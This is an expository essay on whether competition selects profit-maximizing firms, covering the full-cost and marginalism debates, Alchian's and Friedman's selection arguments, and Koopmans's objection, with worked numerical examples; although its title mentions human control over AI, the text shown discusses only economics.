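# Does competition select profit maximizers? Alchian and Friedman's argument and costly human control over AI

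## Why did economists need an argument from selection?

In economics, the selection argument is the claim that competition removes or shrinks firms that do not maximize profit, so profit maximizers come to dominate their markets. It addresses whether competition will drive out a firm whose owners give up some profit for something else, such as an easier life, a loyal workforce or a moral principle. The best-known versions come from two American economists, Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953. Both wrote after a decade in which other economists had asked businessmen how they set prices and hired workers, and had heard answers that did not fit the textbooks.

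### The textbook firm

Profit is a firm's income from sales minus its costs. Economists count among those costs the ordinary return the owners could have earned by investing their money elsewhere, so a firm with zero profit still earns its owners that return. A profit maximizer is a firm that chooses the available action with the highest expected profit. The textbook firm finds that action by comparing marginal cost, which is what one more unit adds to total cost, with marginal revenue, which is what selling that unit adds to income. Making another unit raises profit as long as marginal revenue exceeds marginal cost, and the firm should stop when the two are equal.

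A workshop makes tables and sells them for $50 each. It pays $40 a day in rent however many it makes, and each extra table adds more to its other costs than the one before, because the workers get in each other's way.

| Tables per day | Total cost | Marginal cost | Profit at a price of $50 | Profit at a price of $42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | – | −$40 | −$40 |
| 1 | $60 | $20 | −$10 | −$18 |
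| 2 | $90 | $30 | $10 | −$6 |
| 3 | $126 | $36 | $24 | $0 |
| 4 | $172 | $46 | $28 | −$4 |
| 5 | $232 | $60 | $18 | −$22 |

At $50 the fourth table is worth making, because it adds $46 to costs and $50 to income. The fifth would add $60 to costs, so the workshop stops at four and earns $28 a day.

Marginal revenue equals the price here because the example assumes perfect competition, in which new firms can enter freely and so many firms sell the same good that none can move the price by changing its own output. A workshop with fewer rivals might have to lower its price to sell more. Suppose it could sell three tables at $50 each, but could sell four only by charging $46 for each. The fourth table would raise its income from $150 to $184. That extra $34 is less than the table costs, so the workshop would do better to stop at three.

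Free entry makes the question about forgone profit serious. A profit of $28 a day attracts newcomers, who add to supply and lower the price. If the newcomers have the same costs, the price settles at $42, the lowest average cost in the table. At that price, a workshop that makes three tables breaks even, and making any other number loses money. If an owner spends $5 a day on something customers will not pay for, the workshop earns $23 a day instead of $28 when the price is $50, and can continue indefinitely. At $42 it loses $5 a day, which somebody has to cover.

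The same reasoning applies to hiring. A profit maximizer hires workers until the last one adds only as much to the firm's income as that worker costs. George Stigler, then at the University of Minnesota, illustrated this with invented figures in *The Economics of Minimum Wage Legislation* (1946). In his example, an additional worker is worth $36 to an employer who has 10, $28 to one who has 50 and $24 to one who has 70. An employer who must take the market wage as given would therefore hire 70 workers at $24 but only 50 at $28, so a higher wage reduces employment.

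### The Oxford interviews

In the 1930s, a group of Oxford economists who were meeting businessmen to discuss the business cycle began asking them how they set prices. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported the answers of 38 firms in *Price Theory and Business Behaviour* (1939): 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. They used written questions, followed up in conversation, to find out whether anyone in business compared marginal cost with marginal revenue. They had little success in getting even the information needed for the comparison. Most of the businessmen were vague about how strongly sales would respond to a change in price, many had never tried to estimate it, and a good number thought this response had little or nothing to do with setting a price.

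The firms used a simpler method. They took the direct cost of a unit, mainly labour and materials, added a percentage for overheads, and then added a conventional profit margin, often 10 per cent. Hall and Hitch called this the "full cost" principle. In the workshop above, an owner who expected to sell four tables a day would start with $33 a table for labour and materials, add $10 for rent and then 10 per cent for profit, and charge $47.30. The owner could work this out without knowing what buyers would do at another price. Some firms worked backwards, starting from a customary price and changing the quality of the article until its full cost matched that price.

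Twelve of the 38 firms always priced at full cost, and 15 did so in normal times. Three more, all in textiles, believed in the principle but could not follow it in a trade that had been depressed for years. The other eight set prices differently, one of them more or less as a textbook monopolist would. Of the 30 firms that accepted the principle, only two would charge more than full cost in an exceptional boom, but 12 of the 18 that did not always follow it said they would charge less if trade became bad enough.

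The reasons were partly moral. Five firms believed that full cost was the right price, and eight had what Hall and Hitch describe as a quasi-moral objection to selling below it. The commercial reasons mostly concerned rivals. Firms expected competitors to match a price cut but not a price rise, so a cut would win few customers and a rise would lose many.

Hall and Hitch drew this pair of beliefs as a demand curve with a kink at the going price. Selling one more unit requires a price cut that rivals will match, so it brings in very little extra revenue, while raising the price means selling fewer units and losing a lot of revenue. Marginal revenue therefore drops abruptly at the going price, and as long as marginal cost lies between the values before and after the drop, the going price is the most profitable one. Over a wide range of conditions, a manager who ignored marginal cost and left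 the price alone would do the same thing as a profit maximizer.

The interviews were therefore strong evidence that managers did not calculate at the margin, but much weaker evidence that their prices differed from those such calculation would produce. Hall and Hitch recognized the difference, remarking that if the rule maximized profits at all, it did so as an accidental, or possibly evolutionary, by-product. They did not develop the idea, and Alchian took up a similar one eleven years later.

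Hall and Hitch also acknowledged that their sample was too small and that, since they had reached the firms through personal introductions, the people they met were probably abler than average. They attached no importance to the exact percentages. Masaji Miyasaka, who later translated the whole article into Japanese, thought that critics made too much of the numbers, and held in *A Study of Full Cost Principle* that such work should be judged by the depth of its interviews. That is a fair defence of what Hall and Hitch found about how businessmen think, but it gives less support to any claim about profit, because nobody measured how much the firms would have earned at other prices.

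### Lester's questionnaires

Richard Lester, a labour economist at Princeton, studied employment rather than prices. His *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems* (1946) examined wages and employment from the individual firm's point of view and did not claim to connect that view with economic theory at large. He mailed questionnaires to manufacturers, many of them in the American South, asking what decided how many people they employed and what they did when wages went up.

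The firms answered the first question mainly by pointing to demand for their products, with wages far behind. In answering the second, they gave more weight to better methods and greater sales effort than to cutting output. These answers fit poorly with the hiring rule, in which the wage is one of the two things an employer compares. Economists measure how employment responds to wages by the elasticity of demand for labour, the percentage by which employment falls when wages rise by one per cent. Standard theory predicts an elasticity above zero, but findings like Lester's imply that it is almost zero.

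The evidence has a weakness, because managers asked what determines employment will naturally think of what has varied most in recent memory, which for most manufacturers is orders. Wages may matter a good deal but not come to mind if they have moved less than sales. Ranking factors by importance also doesn't measure the size of their effects, so a firm could rank wages last and still employ somewhat fewer people each time they rose.

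### The replies

Fritz Machlup, an Austrian-born economist, answered Lester within the year, and the exchange filled six articles and notes in the *American Economic Review* between March 1946 and March 1947. Two decades later, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) recalled that the part of his reply that people remembered was about a driver overtaking a truck.

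A theory of overtaking would have to include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration the driver has in reserve. Drivers size up the situation without calculating any of this, but speed and distance still matter to their decision. Machlup thought the critics of marginal analysis had missed the same point about business. They believed they had refuted the theory by showing that managers could not, or did not, do the calculations, but it requires only that managers act roughly as they would if they had done them.

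The same point was a reason to distrust questionnaires. Many drivers asked to rank the factors that decide when they overtake will not mention the speed of the oncoming car in the terms the theory uses. Similarly, managers who say they hire according to orders may be weighing labour costs when they decide which orders are worth taking. On this view, surveys show how people describe their judgment, and the theory should be tested against data on prices and quantities.

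Machlup added a second defence that did not depend on what managers think. When fog comes down, one can predict that traffic will slow and accidents will become more frequent, but not that any particular driver will slow down. He argued that price theory is likewise built to predict general effects, such as how a rise in wages will affect the price of cotton textiles, rather than what the X Corporation will charge. A few firms that fail to respond would then not count against the theory, just as a few drivers who fail to slow down would not count against the prediction about traffic.

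Machlup himself said that this defence works only when there are many sellers, just as the prediction about fog holds only when there are many cars on the road. With few sellers, the quirks of each one matter, and he had accepted since the late 1930s that the theory then needs a richer account of how firms behave. But Hall and Hitch had reported that markets with few sellers, each watching the others, were extremely common in manufacturing, so the argument from large numbers was weakest for the kind of firm they had interviewed.

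Machlup also changed his position. In 1946 he wrote that the costs and revenues in the theory were those "perceived or fancied" by the businessmen whose actions it explained. That makes the theory very hard to refute, since any price is the best one for a manager with suitable beliefs about costs and customers. By 1967 he had withdrawn the 1946 sentence as an error. He now held that the firm in price theory is a link in the explanation of how a change in conditions leads to a change in prices, not a real business.

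Stigler replied directly to Lester in a four-page note, *Professor Lester and the marginalists* (Stigler, 1947). His earlier article on minimum wages, which appeared three months after Lester's and does not mention it, is more relevant here. One passage discusses the idea that a wage rise might shock complacent employers into adopting better methods that would have been profitable all along. If that happened often, a legal minimum wage need not destroy jobs, and many firms must have been far from maximizing profit.

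Stigler doubted it, especially for low-wage industries. Employers there already had a strong reason to economize on labour, because it was a large part of their costs. In ten of the 14 low-wage industries he listed, wages were a larger share of value added than in manufacturing as a whole. These industries were also competitive, and he wrote that their owners could not be easy-going traditionalists because vigorous competition in national markets "does not attract or tolerate such men".

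That half-sentence states the selection argument, which is that competition keeps slack firms from entering and removes those already there. Stigler offered no evidence for either claim. His figures cover wages and payrolls in 1939, not which firms had closed or why. He treated the argument as following from the industries being competitive.

The same article contains a case in which Lester's finding and profit maximization can both be true. Suppose that an employer has to offer higher pay to attract more workers, and has to pay everybody the same. In Stigler's invented figures, 40 workers will come for $18 each and 50 for $20. Hiring the extra ten raises the wage bill from $720 to $1,000, or $28 for each of them. The last of them is worth $28 to the firm, so the employer stops at 50. If a law then sets the wage at $24, hiring fewer workers no longer keeps the wage down, and the employer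 does best to hire 70. Stigler thought this of little use in defending a national minimum wage, because the right figure would differ between firms, between occupations and from year to year. But it does mean, contrary to Lester, that steady employment after a wage rise is not enough to show that an employer ignores profit.

### What was still missing in 1950

Machlup called the result a draw, and on the main issue that seems right. Textbooks kept teaching marginal analysis while journals kept publishing alternatives to it. The surveys had made it very hard to believe that managers usually calculate marginal cost and marginal revenue, but they had not shown that firms choose prices or employment levels that a profit maximizer would reject. Even the observed behaviour could maximize profit if the firm faced a kinked demand curve or could influence wages.

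The defenders' argument also had a gap. Saying that managers behave as if they had done the sums implies that something brings their habits close to the most profitable ones, but neither Machlup's analogy with a driver nor the doubts about questionnaires explained what that was. The driver is a convincing example because we have reason to trust a driver's judgment. Drivers practise every day, those who misjudge the road find out at once, and the worst do not keep driving for long. A manager may set a price only once or twice a year, in conditions that never quite repeat, and a poor choice usually means a somewhat smaller profit that could have had a dozen other causes.

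The two obvious explanations were that managers might learn from results and from each other, or that the market might weed out those who got it wrong, as Stigler had assumed in passing. In 1950 Alchian granted the critics' main point, that firms facing an uncertain future cannot calculate how to maximize profit, and asked which firms survive. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *'Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory,' by Armen Alchian*, presents that concession as the source of the article's strength. Friedman conceded much less. As Melitz (1965) reads him in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, he denied that there was any logical basis for testing profit maximization in the way the surveys had tried.

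## What did Alchian argue in 1950?

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian argued that economists could keep marginal analysis without assuming that firms maximize profit. Even if no firm can tell beforehand which action will earn the most, some will make money and others will lose it. An economist who knows what firms need to survive can then predict which kinds will remain. The paper contains no equations or data.

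Alchian taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and worked for RAND, a research organization financed largely by the US Air Force. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces Alchian's concern with uncertainty to his work at RAND. There he tested the formulas that contractors used to predict how much labour an aircraft would need. For a run of 1,000 aircraft, the predictions were wrong by 25 per cent on average. He concluded that nobody could choose reliably between two programmes unless they differed by more than the likely error. Alchian's 1950 paper grew out of a class on the exchange between Lester and Machlup. He thought the point too obvious to publish, but a colleague, Stephen Enke, urged him to write it up.

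### Choosing under uncertainty

Suppose a workshop owner must choose between two new designs. Design A is equally likely to make $60 a day or lose $20. Design B is equally likely to make $10 or $20. The owner may be able to tell afterward which design would have earned more. But the instruction to choose the more profitable design doesn't help beforehand, because A will earn more than B if it makes a profit and less if it makes a loss.

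Alchian defined uncertainty as overlap between the possible results of different actions, and he credited the argument to the econometrician Gerhard Tintner. The overlap arises partly because people cannot foresee the future, and partly because they cannot solve problems with many variables even when a best answer exists.

Design A averages $20 in profit and B averages $15, so a textbook profit maximizer would choose A. Alchian thought that choosing by the average begged the question, because an average ignores how widely the results are spread. An owner might sensibly prefer B, and Alchian did not think economists had yet found a satisfactory rule for ranking such choices.

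Alchian called profit maximization "meaningless" as a guide to action under uncertainty. That is too strong if profit means expected profit, since an owner who knows the odds can follow the rule. But owners seldom know the odds, and a firm has to pay its bills out of realized profit, not expected profit. An owner who cannot survive a loss has an even chance of closing with A but is certain to stay open with B, despite its lower average profit.

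### Better than actual rivals

Alchian argued that even if firms cannot identify the best action, those that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result. In his words, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." He compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A firm has to be better than its actual competitors, but it need not match the best firm imaginable.

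For example, the table-making workshops have a lowest possible cost of $42 a table, which they reach by making three a day. Suppose that every workshop makes four out of habit. Four tables cost $172, or $43 each, so free entry brings the price down only to $43. The workshops all cover their costs and stay open, but none is maximizing profit, since any of them could earn $3 a day by making three tables. An owner who happened to make three could spend $2 a day on a moral principle and still earn more than the others.

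This lasts only until enough workshops try making three tables. The price then falls to $42. At that price, a workshop making four tables loses $4 a day, and the owner with the principle loses $2. How much profit a firm can afford to give up therefore depends on what its rivals have actually tried.

Alchian considered the argument that the two standards coincide under perfect competition, because only firms producing in the cheapest way would break even. He objected that this obscures an important difference by relying on a very implausible assumption. His own wording obscures a smaller difference, because he treats making a profit and being better than one's rivals as nearly the same thing. Even the best firm may lose money in a shrinking trade, and the worst may make a profit in a booming one.

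### Travellers without foresight

Alchian began with a model in which nobody has foresight, to show what selection can do on its own. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has filling stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that soon only the cars on it will still be moving. Someone who saw only those cars might praise their drivers for planning well. If the fuel supply then moves to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

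Alchian wrote that the environment adopts the survivors, rather than the survivors adapting to it. He gave the example of a plant that seems to grow towards the sunny side of a building. The leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, without the plant wanting anything.

The prediction about the traffic works only if somebody has taken the road with fuel. If nobody has, all the cars stop, and knowing where the fuel is does not help to predict which will keep going. The example also understates how serious failure is in business, because a stranded car can wait for fuel, while a bankrupt firm usually cannot wait for its market to come back.

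Alchian thought that random choice could produce much variety. If enough people bet at random on eight horse races, somebody will pick all eight winners. With five horses in each race, about one bettor in 390,000 would do so. He added that well-informed people disagree when the evidence is poor, so the spread of their careful decisions may be indistinguishable from one produced by tossing coins.

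### Luck and long survival

Alchian argued that luck could explain why some firms last for generations. He used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians form pairs and toss coins against each other, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs.

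These figures are easy to check. Two players can be level only after an even number of tosses. The chance that they have not been level after any of the first 2n tosses equals the chance that they are level at toss 2n, according to a summary of results on random walks by the University of Southern California (USC, 2023). That chance is the number of ways of choosing n tosses out of 2n, divided by 2^(2n), which gives 1/2 after two tosses and 3/8 after four. For large n it is very close to 1/√(πn), the form that Bru, Bru and Chung (2009) give in *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*, their history of Borel's work on the problem.

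| Time played | Tosses | Chance of never having been level | Pairs left, on average, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 28,800 | 1 in 213 | 4,700 |
| One year | 10.5 million | 1 in 4,060 | 246 |
| Ten years | 105 million | 1 in 12,850 | 78 |
| A hundred years | 1.05 billion | 1 in 40,600 | 25 |
| A thousand years | 10.5 billion | 1 in 128,500 | 8 |

Alchian's numbers are therefore slightly high, but of the right order of magnitude. They may come from a rougher version of the rule. Borel put the chance at about one in a thousand for a million tosses, which is one over the square root of the number of tosses. Applying this to the Parisians gives 98 pairs after ten years and 10 after a thousand.

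Most pairs stop almost at once, but the rest drop out more and more slowly. Bru and colleagues explain that once one player is well ahead, the lead fluctuates around its new level instead of heading back to zero. Playing four times as long only halves the number of pairs left. A pair that has lasted a hundred years has a 95 per cent chance of lasting another ten. So if old firms fail less often than young ones, that alone does not show that they have learned anything.

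The player in this game most like a firm is one who wins the first toss and stays in business as long as total winnings remain above zero. A player who has been ahead for a century looks very skilled to an outside observer.

Alchian argued that a business's survival for a century is no evidence of skill unless we know how many businesses started and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. Twenty-five surviving pairs of coin-tossers would be unremarkable after a century if a million pairs had started, but luck could hardly explain them if only a hundred had. More pairs also last when they toss less often. If the Parisians tossed once a month instead of once a second, about 23,000 of the million pairs would last a hundred years. Alchian added that one might even say there were too few old firms for luck to be the explanation, though he gave no count of them.

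This is a warning against inferring merit from survival, but some later work that builds on the paper does that. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) argue that the conservatism and bureaucracy of profitable firms may restrain the biases of the people in them, and that the persistence of these features is strong evidence that they do. A feature shared by many surviving firms is better evidence than one firm's long life, but we would also need to know how common the feature was among firms that failed.

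### Wages without adjustment

Alchian then used selection to reconcile the surveys with marginal analysis. Suppose that wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that use less labour for each unit of capital have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses less labour relative to capital, as marginal analysis predicts.

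In an invented example, a hundred workshops each take in $215 a day. Fifty employ ten workers and spend $100 a day on machinery, and the other fifty employ six workers and spend $140. At a wage of $10 a day, every workshop has costs of $200 and earns $15. When the wage rises to $12, the workshops with ten workers lose $5 a day, while those with six still earn $3. If the price of their product does not change and the losing workshops close, the average number of workers per workshop falls from eight to six, although no manager has dismissed anyone in response to the higher wage.

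The change comes entirely from selection, meaning that some firms grow and others shrink or close. Lester had asked only about adjustment, in which existing firms alter what they do. Alchian concluded that questionnaires like Lester's could not test the marginal theory of wages and employment. His conclusion holds only if firms differ to begin with and the losing ones close. If all hundred workshops had used the same mix of labour and machinery, the average could not have changed in this way, and managers' accounts of their own responses would matter much more.

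The prediction is about firms as a group and need not hold for any one of them. Alchian compared it to physics, where atoms follow laws without knowing them. Levallois considers this the paper's main idea, more important than the comparison with biology. On this reading, firms are like the molecules of a gas, which each move erratically even though the pressure of the gas is predictable.

### Imitation and trial and error

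Alchian first showed what selection could do without foresight, then put purposeful behaviour back into the model. Businesspeople who cannot calculate the best action can still see which firms are doing well, and they copy what those firms seem to have in common. He thought this imitation explained conventional mark-ups, customary accounting ratios and the habit of following a rival's prices. On this account, firms used the pricing rule that Hall and Hitch had found in Oxford because it had once worked for some firm and others had copied it.

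Copying also protects managers from blame, because a new idea that fails looks inexcusable. But conditions change, and success often depends on dropping a rule at the right moment. People call rule-breakers innovators if they prosper and reckless if they fail. Some innovation is accidental. A firm that copies a rival badly may gain an unintended feature, do well because of it, and be copied in turn.

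Alchian doubted that firms could find the most profitable action by trial and error. They would have to know whether each trial had succeeded, and every step towards the best position would have to be an improvement. He illustrated the second requirement with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can reach the top of one rock by always crawling upwards, but it might have to climb down first or jump to another rock to reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a firm that abandons every change that lowers its profit may never find a much better method that costs money to introduce.

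A changing environment makes even the first requirement hard to meet. If a workshop raises its price in the same month that a competitor opens nearby, and sales fall, the owner cannot tell which change caused the drop. Alchian thought that in such conditions a firm learns little more than whether its results are tolerable. If the best methods emerge, it is because many firms try many things and some survive.

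Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Edith Penrose criticized this analogy with biology in 1952, and Alchian replied the next year that his theory did not depend on it.

### What firms actually try

Alchian argued that how common a practice becomes depends both on how likely firms are to try it and on how likely it is to survive once they do, so selection cannot make a practice common if no firm tries it. Suppose that 10 firms use a practice that gives them a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, while 5,000 use one that gives them a 30 per cent chance. After a year, about 9 of the first group and 1,500 of the second remain. If no new firms enter and none changes its practice, the better practice does not become the more common one until the sixth year, when only about nine firms are left in total.

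Alchian accepted that the two chances are probably related, since people look for things that work, but he saw no reason to assume a close relation. Economists who predict the effect of a tax or a minimum wage by comparing one ideal position with another are therefore assuming that firms were already near the ideal.

### What Alchian declined to claim

Alchian used the random model only as a starting point, and did not say that businesspeople act at random or without purpose. He also did not side with critics who thought marginal analysis useless for describing what firms do. He thought the evidence was heavily against trial and error working in practice, but offered no proof that it fails. He called the whole approach a conjecture worth testing, and mentioned encouraging preliminary work without presenting any of it.

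Alchian also declined to claim that firms end up doing what a perfectly informed profit maximizer would do. He wrote that an economist who argued this "may be pushing his luck too far". In a footnote, he allowed that readers might take his argument as a reason why a model of maximizing firms could predict well, but he immediately referred them back to the dangers.

Many summaries nevertheless attribute something close to that claim to him. According to the biography of Alchian at Econlib, an online economics library, he argued that the firms that survive are those that came close to maximizing profits, by luck or by design. Levallois goes further and reads him as saying that industries tend over time to consist only of maximizers. Rosolino Candela, writing for Econlib in 2021, rejects such readings and blames them largely on Friedman's influence.

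The text mostly supports Candela, though one passage gives the other side some support. In it, Alchian says that survival may push the surviving firms towards an optimum that none of them can know, either through repeated trials or because more of the firms that happened to be near the optimum survive. But he presents this only as a possibility, and in both cases the outcome depends on what firms have actually tried.

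## What did Friedman add, and does "as if" follow?

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, went further than Alchian. He claimed that, under a wide range of circumstances, individual firms behave as if they were trying to maximize their expected returns and knew everything they needed to succeed. Most of the essay is about how to judge any scientific theory, and the argument from selection takes up one paragraph.

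### Judging theories by their predictions

Friedman held that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions fit experience, and fit it better than those of its rivals. He did not accept the realism of a theory's assumptions as a separate test. The predictions may concern past events, as long as the person making them doesn't already know what happened.

Friedman's first example came from physics. A body falling in a vacuum covers ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. A ball dropped from a 100-foot roof should therefore land after 2.5 seconds, and it very nearly does, even though it falls through air. A feather takes much longer. The formula also fails for a ball dropped from an aircraft at 30,000 feet. It predicts that the ball will reach 800 feet per second after 10,000 feet and keep accelerating steadily, but air resistance limits a real ball to a top speed that it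 reaches well before the ground.

Friedman concluded that the useful question about the formula for falling bodies is where it works, and he considered the answer part of the theory. He thought it was pointless to ask whether air pressure is close enough to zero.

By this standard, the surveys of businessmen were irrelevant. Friedman compared them to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they had lived so long. He complained that both sides in the Lester-Machlup exchange had argued about how managers make decisions and had largely neglected whether the theory's implications were true. He credited Lester with some relevant evidence about how employment had responded to minimum wages in the United States and to a German government plan. Of the other contributors, only Stigler had discussed this evidence.

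### From leaves to firms

Friedman then suggested that the leaves on a tree grow as if each one sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free position. This correctly predicts that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, except where something shades that side. Leaves grow better where there is more light, which produces the same pattern even though they do not seek anything. Friedman noted that Alchian had independently used a similar example.

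Another example came from Friedman's earlier work with the statistician Leonard Savage. One could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knew the mathematics of colliding balls and calculated each shot instantly. No player does this, but players are experts only if they can get essentially the same results.

Friedman thought it a short step from there to firms. He argued that managers would be unlikely to stay in business for long unless their behaviour came close to maximizing returns, whether it resulted from habit, chance or anything else. A firm that happened to act as an informed maximizer would prosper and gain the means to expand, while other firms would tend to lose resources and could survive only with outside money.

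Firms also commonly earn less than the maximum profit without losing resources. When tables sell for $50, the table-making workshop earns $28 a day by making four and $24 by making three, so it can make three and still earn a profit. Friedman's description fits only when competition has pushed the price down to $42, where the workshop breaks even by making three tables a day and loses money by making any other number.

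Friedman's billiard player example has the same weakness. A player who sinks seven difficult shots out of ten can be a champion if nobody else sinks more than six. We call players experts because they beat other players, which is closer to Alchian's standard for firms than to Friedman's.

Friedman also set aside the difference between expected and realized profit as unimportant for his argument about method. He wrote of "expected returns" because, as he acknowledged in a footnote citing Alchian, nobody can deliberately maximize realized profit in advance. But the difference matters for the argument about selection, because an owner who always chooses the highest expected profit may go bankrupt while a more cautious rival survives.

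### Two separate defences

Friedman called the hypothesis's record in use "even more important" evidence than selection. He said economists had applied the hypothesis to countless specific problems and its implications had repeatedly failed to be contradicted. He admitted that this record was extremely hard to document because it was scattered through memoranda, articles and monographs written for other purposes. He listed none of these cases, but cited the hypothesis's long use and the lack of any widely accepted alternative as indirect evidence of its worth.

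Either defence could succeed without the other. If economists had been predicting prices correctly for decades, they could go on using the hypothesis without knowing why it worked. If selection left only firms close to maximizing profit, economists could rely on the hypothesis even for questions on which nobody had tested it.

One such question was whether prejudiced employers can survive in a competitive industry. Friedman discussed the hypothesis that, in such an industry, racial or religious discrimination in hiring would be unrelated to employers' prejudices. Discrimination would be significant only where a worker's race or religion affected customers' willingness to buy or other employees' willingness to work with them. An employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice gives up profit, as does a workshop owner who spends money on a moral principle. The hypothesis therefore implies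 that competition leaves little room for an owner's costly preferences, good or bad, unless customers or employees share them.

Friedman offered no data on this. He expected economists to find the hypothesis plausible, because the assumption of a single-minded pursuit of money had worked well for them elsewhere. He expected sociologists to be more suspicious. He thought neither group's experience was conclusive, and that the decisive test was whether the hypothesis worked for discrimination itself.

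A theory's long use is weak evidence for it, since economists may keep a theory because it is simple or easy to teach. Friedman also did not always apply his own test. Mäki's *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* gives the example of monopolistic competition, Edward Chamberlin's theory of firms that sell similar but not identical products. Friedman criticized economists for adopting it because its assumptions seemed more realistic, but he did not show there that its predictions were worse.

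### Enke's intermediate position

Stephen Enke, who had urged his colleague Alchian to publish, took a position between Alchian's and Friedman's in *On Maximizing Profits* (1951). He argued that when competition is intense, only firms at or near their best possible position survive in the long run. Blume and Easley, in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), quote his conclusion that economists can then predict industry totals "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits".

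| | Alchian | Enke | Friedman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm needs in order to survive | Positive realized profit | Close to maximum profit, if competition is intense | Behaviour close to maximizing expected returns |
| What the argument predicts | Which kinds of firm become more common | Industry totals in the long run | How individual firms behave |
| The part played by competition | Actual rivals set the standard | It must be intense | The passage on selection does not mention it |

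The workshops show why Enke's argument needed intense competition. At $50, a workshop can survive without maximizing profit, but at $42 it would need outside money to do so. At $42, therefore, the same firms meet Alchian's standard and Friedman's.

But even intense competition cannot remove workshops that habitually make four tables if nobody tries making three. Enke's argument therefore also requires that some firm use the best method.

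Friedman dropped Enke's condition and extended the conclusion from industry totals to individual firms. Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, attributes the difference from Alchian partly to their different aims. Alchian warned economists against too much confidence in the maximization hypothesis, while Friedman wanted to restore or increase that confidence.

Vromen writes in *Wat kunnen we leren van evolutie*, an article in Dutch, that selection eventually leaves only the most profitable firms, and that this is exactly what the textbook theory predicts. But the most profitable firms in an industry may still earn less than they could, so the outcome matches the theory only if some firm has found the most profitable course of action.

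### Becker's random buyers

Gary Becker, who had studied under Friedman, showed that some standard predictions do not require maximization. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), he argued that people will on average buy less of a good when its price rises, even if they choose at random, because a higher price limits what they can afford.

In a simple version, each buyer has $12 to divide between bread and other things, and every possible division is equally likely. If bread costs $1 a loaf, a buyer can afford at most 12 loaves and will buy six on average. At $2 a loaf, a buyer can afford at most six and will buy three on average. In general, a buyer with m dollars buys an average of m/(2p) loaves at price p, so the demand curve slopes downward.

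This prediction holds for a large group, because chance differences in what people buy average out, but not for each person in it. Someone who happened to buy two loaves at $1 might buy five at $2.

Becker extended the argument to firms, which cannot go on making losses. Suppose each workshop chooses at random among the numbers of tables that let it cover its costs. At a price of $50 it can choose two, three, four or five, so the average is 3.5. At $42 its only choice is three. Output falls when the price falls, as the textbook predicts, but a workshop that maximized profit would have cut its output from four tables to three, twice the change. At $50, the random workshops also earn an average of $20 a day, compared with $28 for one that maximizes profit.

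This supports one prediction that economists usually derive from the claim that firms behave as if they maximized profit, but it does not support the claim itself, because the same prediction follows from much weaker assumptions. That weakens Friedman's appeal to the theory's past success. He held that a theory must predict better than its alternatives, and a correct prediction about whether sales or employment will rise or fall cannot distinguish firms that maximize profit from firms that merely avoid losses. To tell them apart, economists would have to predict the size of the change or measure how much profit firms were giving up.

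### Koopmans's objection

In *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957), the Yale economist Tjalling Koopmans made the most important objection to Friedman's use of selection. Friedman had made maximization more plausible by pointing to the penalty for departing from it. Koopmans replied that if this penalty is the basis for our belief in maximization, "we should postulate that basis itself". Selection implies maximization only in certain circumstances, so a theory that starts from maximization may be wrong outside those circumstances.

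Suppose that workshops close if they lose money and otherwise carry on as before. This rule can lead to at least three different results:

- If new firms can enter freely and some workshops make three tables a day, the price falls to $42 and only those workshops survive.
- If new firms can enter freely but every workshop makes four, the price settles at $43 and they all survive.
- If something prevents entry and the price stays at $50, workshops that make two, three, four or five tables all survive.

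An economist who assumes maximization will be right in the first case. In the second, the assumption wrongly implies three tables and a price of $42. In the third, it implies that every workshop makes four. The assumption doesn't show which case applies, whereas someone who starts from selection knows to ask about entry and the methods firms already use.

Friedman's own discussion of leaves supports Koopmans. He preferred the explanation based on growth to the one based on leaves seeking sunlight, because the growth explanation belonged to a theory that covered more phenomena and could be contradicted in more ways. A theory of selection among firms has the same advantages over the assumption that they maximize profit.

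### Possible replies

One reply is that the as-if claim concerns only what firms do. Mäki shows that Friedman can be read this way, with maximization describing firms' behaviour rather than their motives or calculations. This is a good answer to critics who relied on surveys, but it does not answer Koopmans's objection that the behaviour itself may not maximize profit.

A better reply is that simple theories are useful even when more general ones exist. Friedman pointed out that physicists do not always allow for air resistance, because the extra accuracy may not be worth the trouble. Mäki, following the philosopher Alan Musgrave, suggests that we can often restate an unrealistic assumption as a true claim about what is negligible. Someone who assumes a vacuum may mean only that air makes no important difference to how this ball falls. Similarly, an economist who assumes maximization may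 mean that firms' departures from it make no important difference to the price of tables.

This would justify the assumption in many cases, but it requires most of what Koopmans wanted. Physicists understand air resistance well enough to know that they can ignore it for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Economists need a similar understanding of selection to know when they can ignore departures from maximization. Mäki agrees with Koopmans that anyone who uses the evolutionary argument must explain how the selection works.

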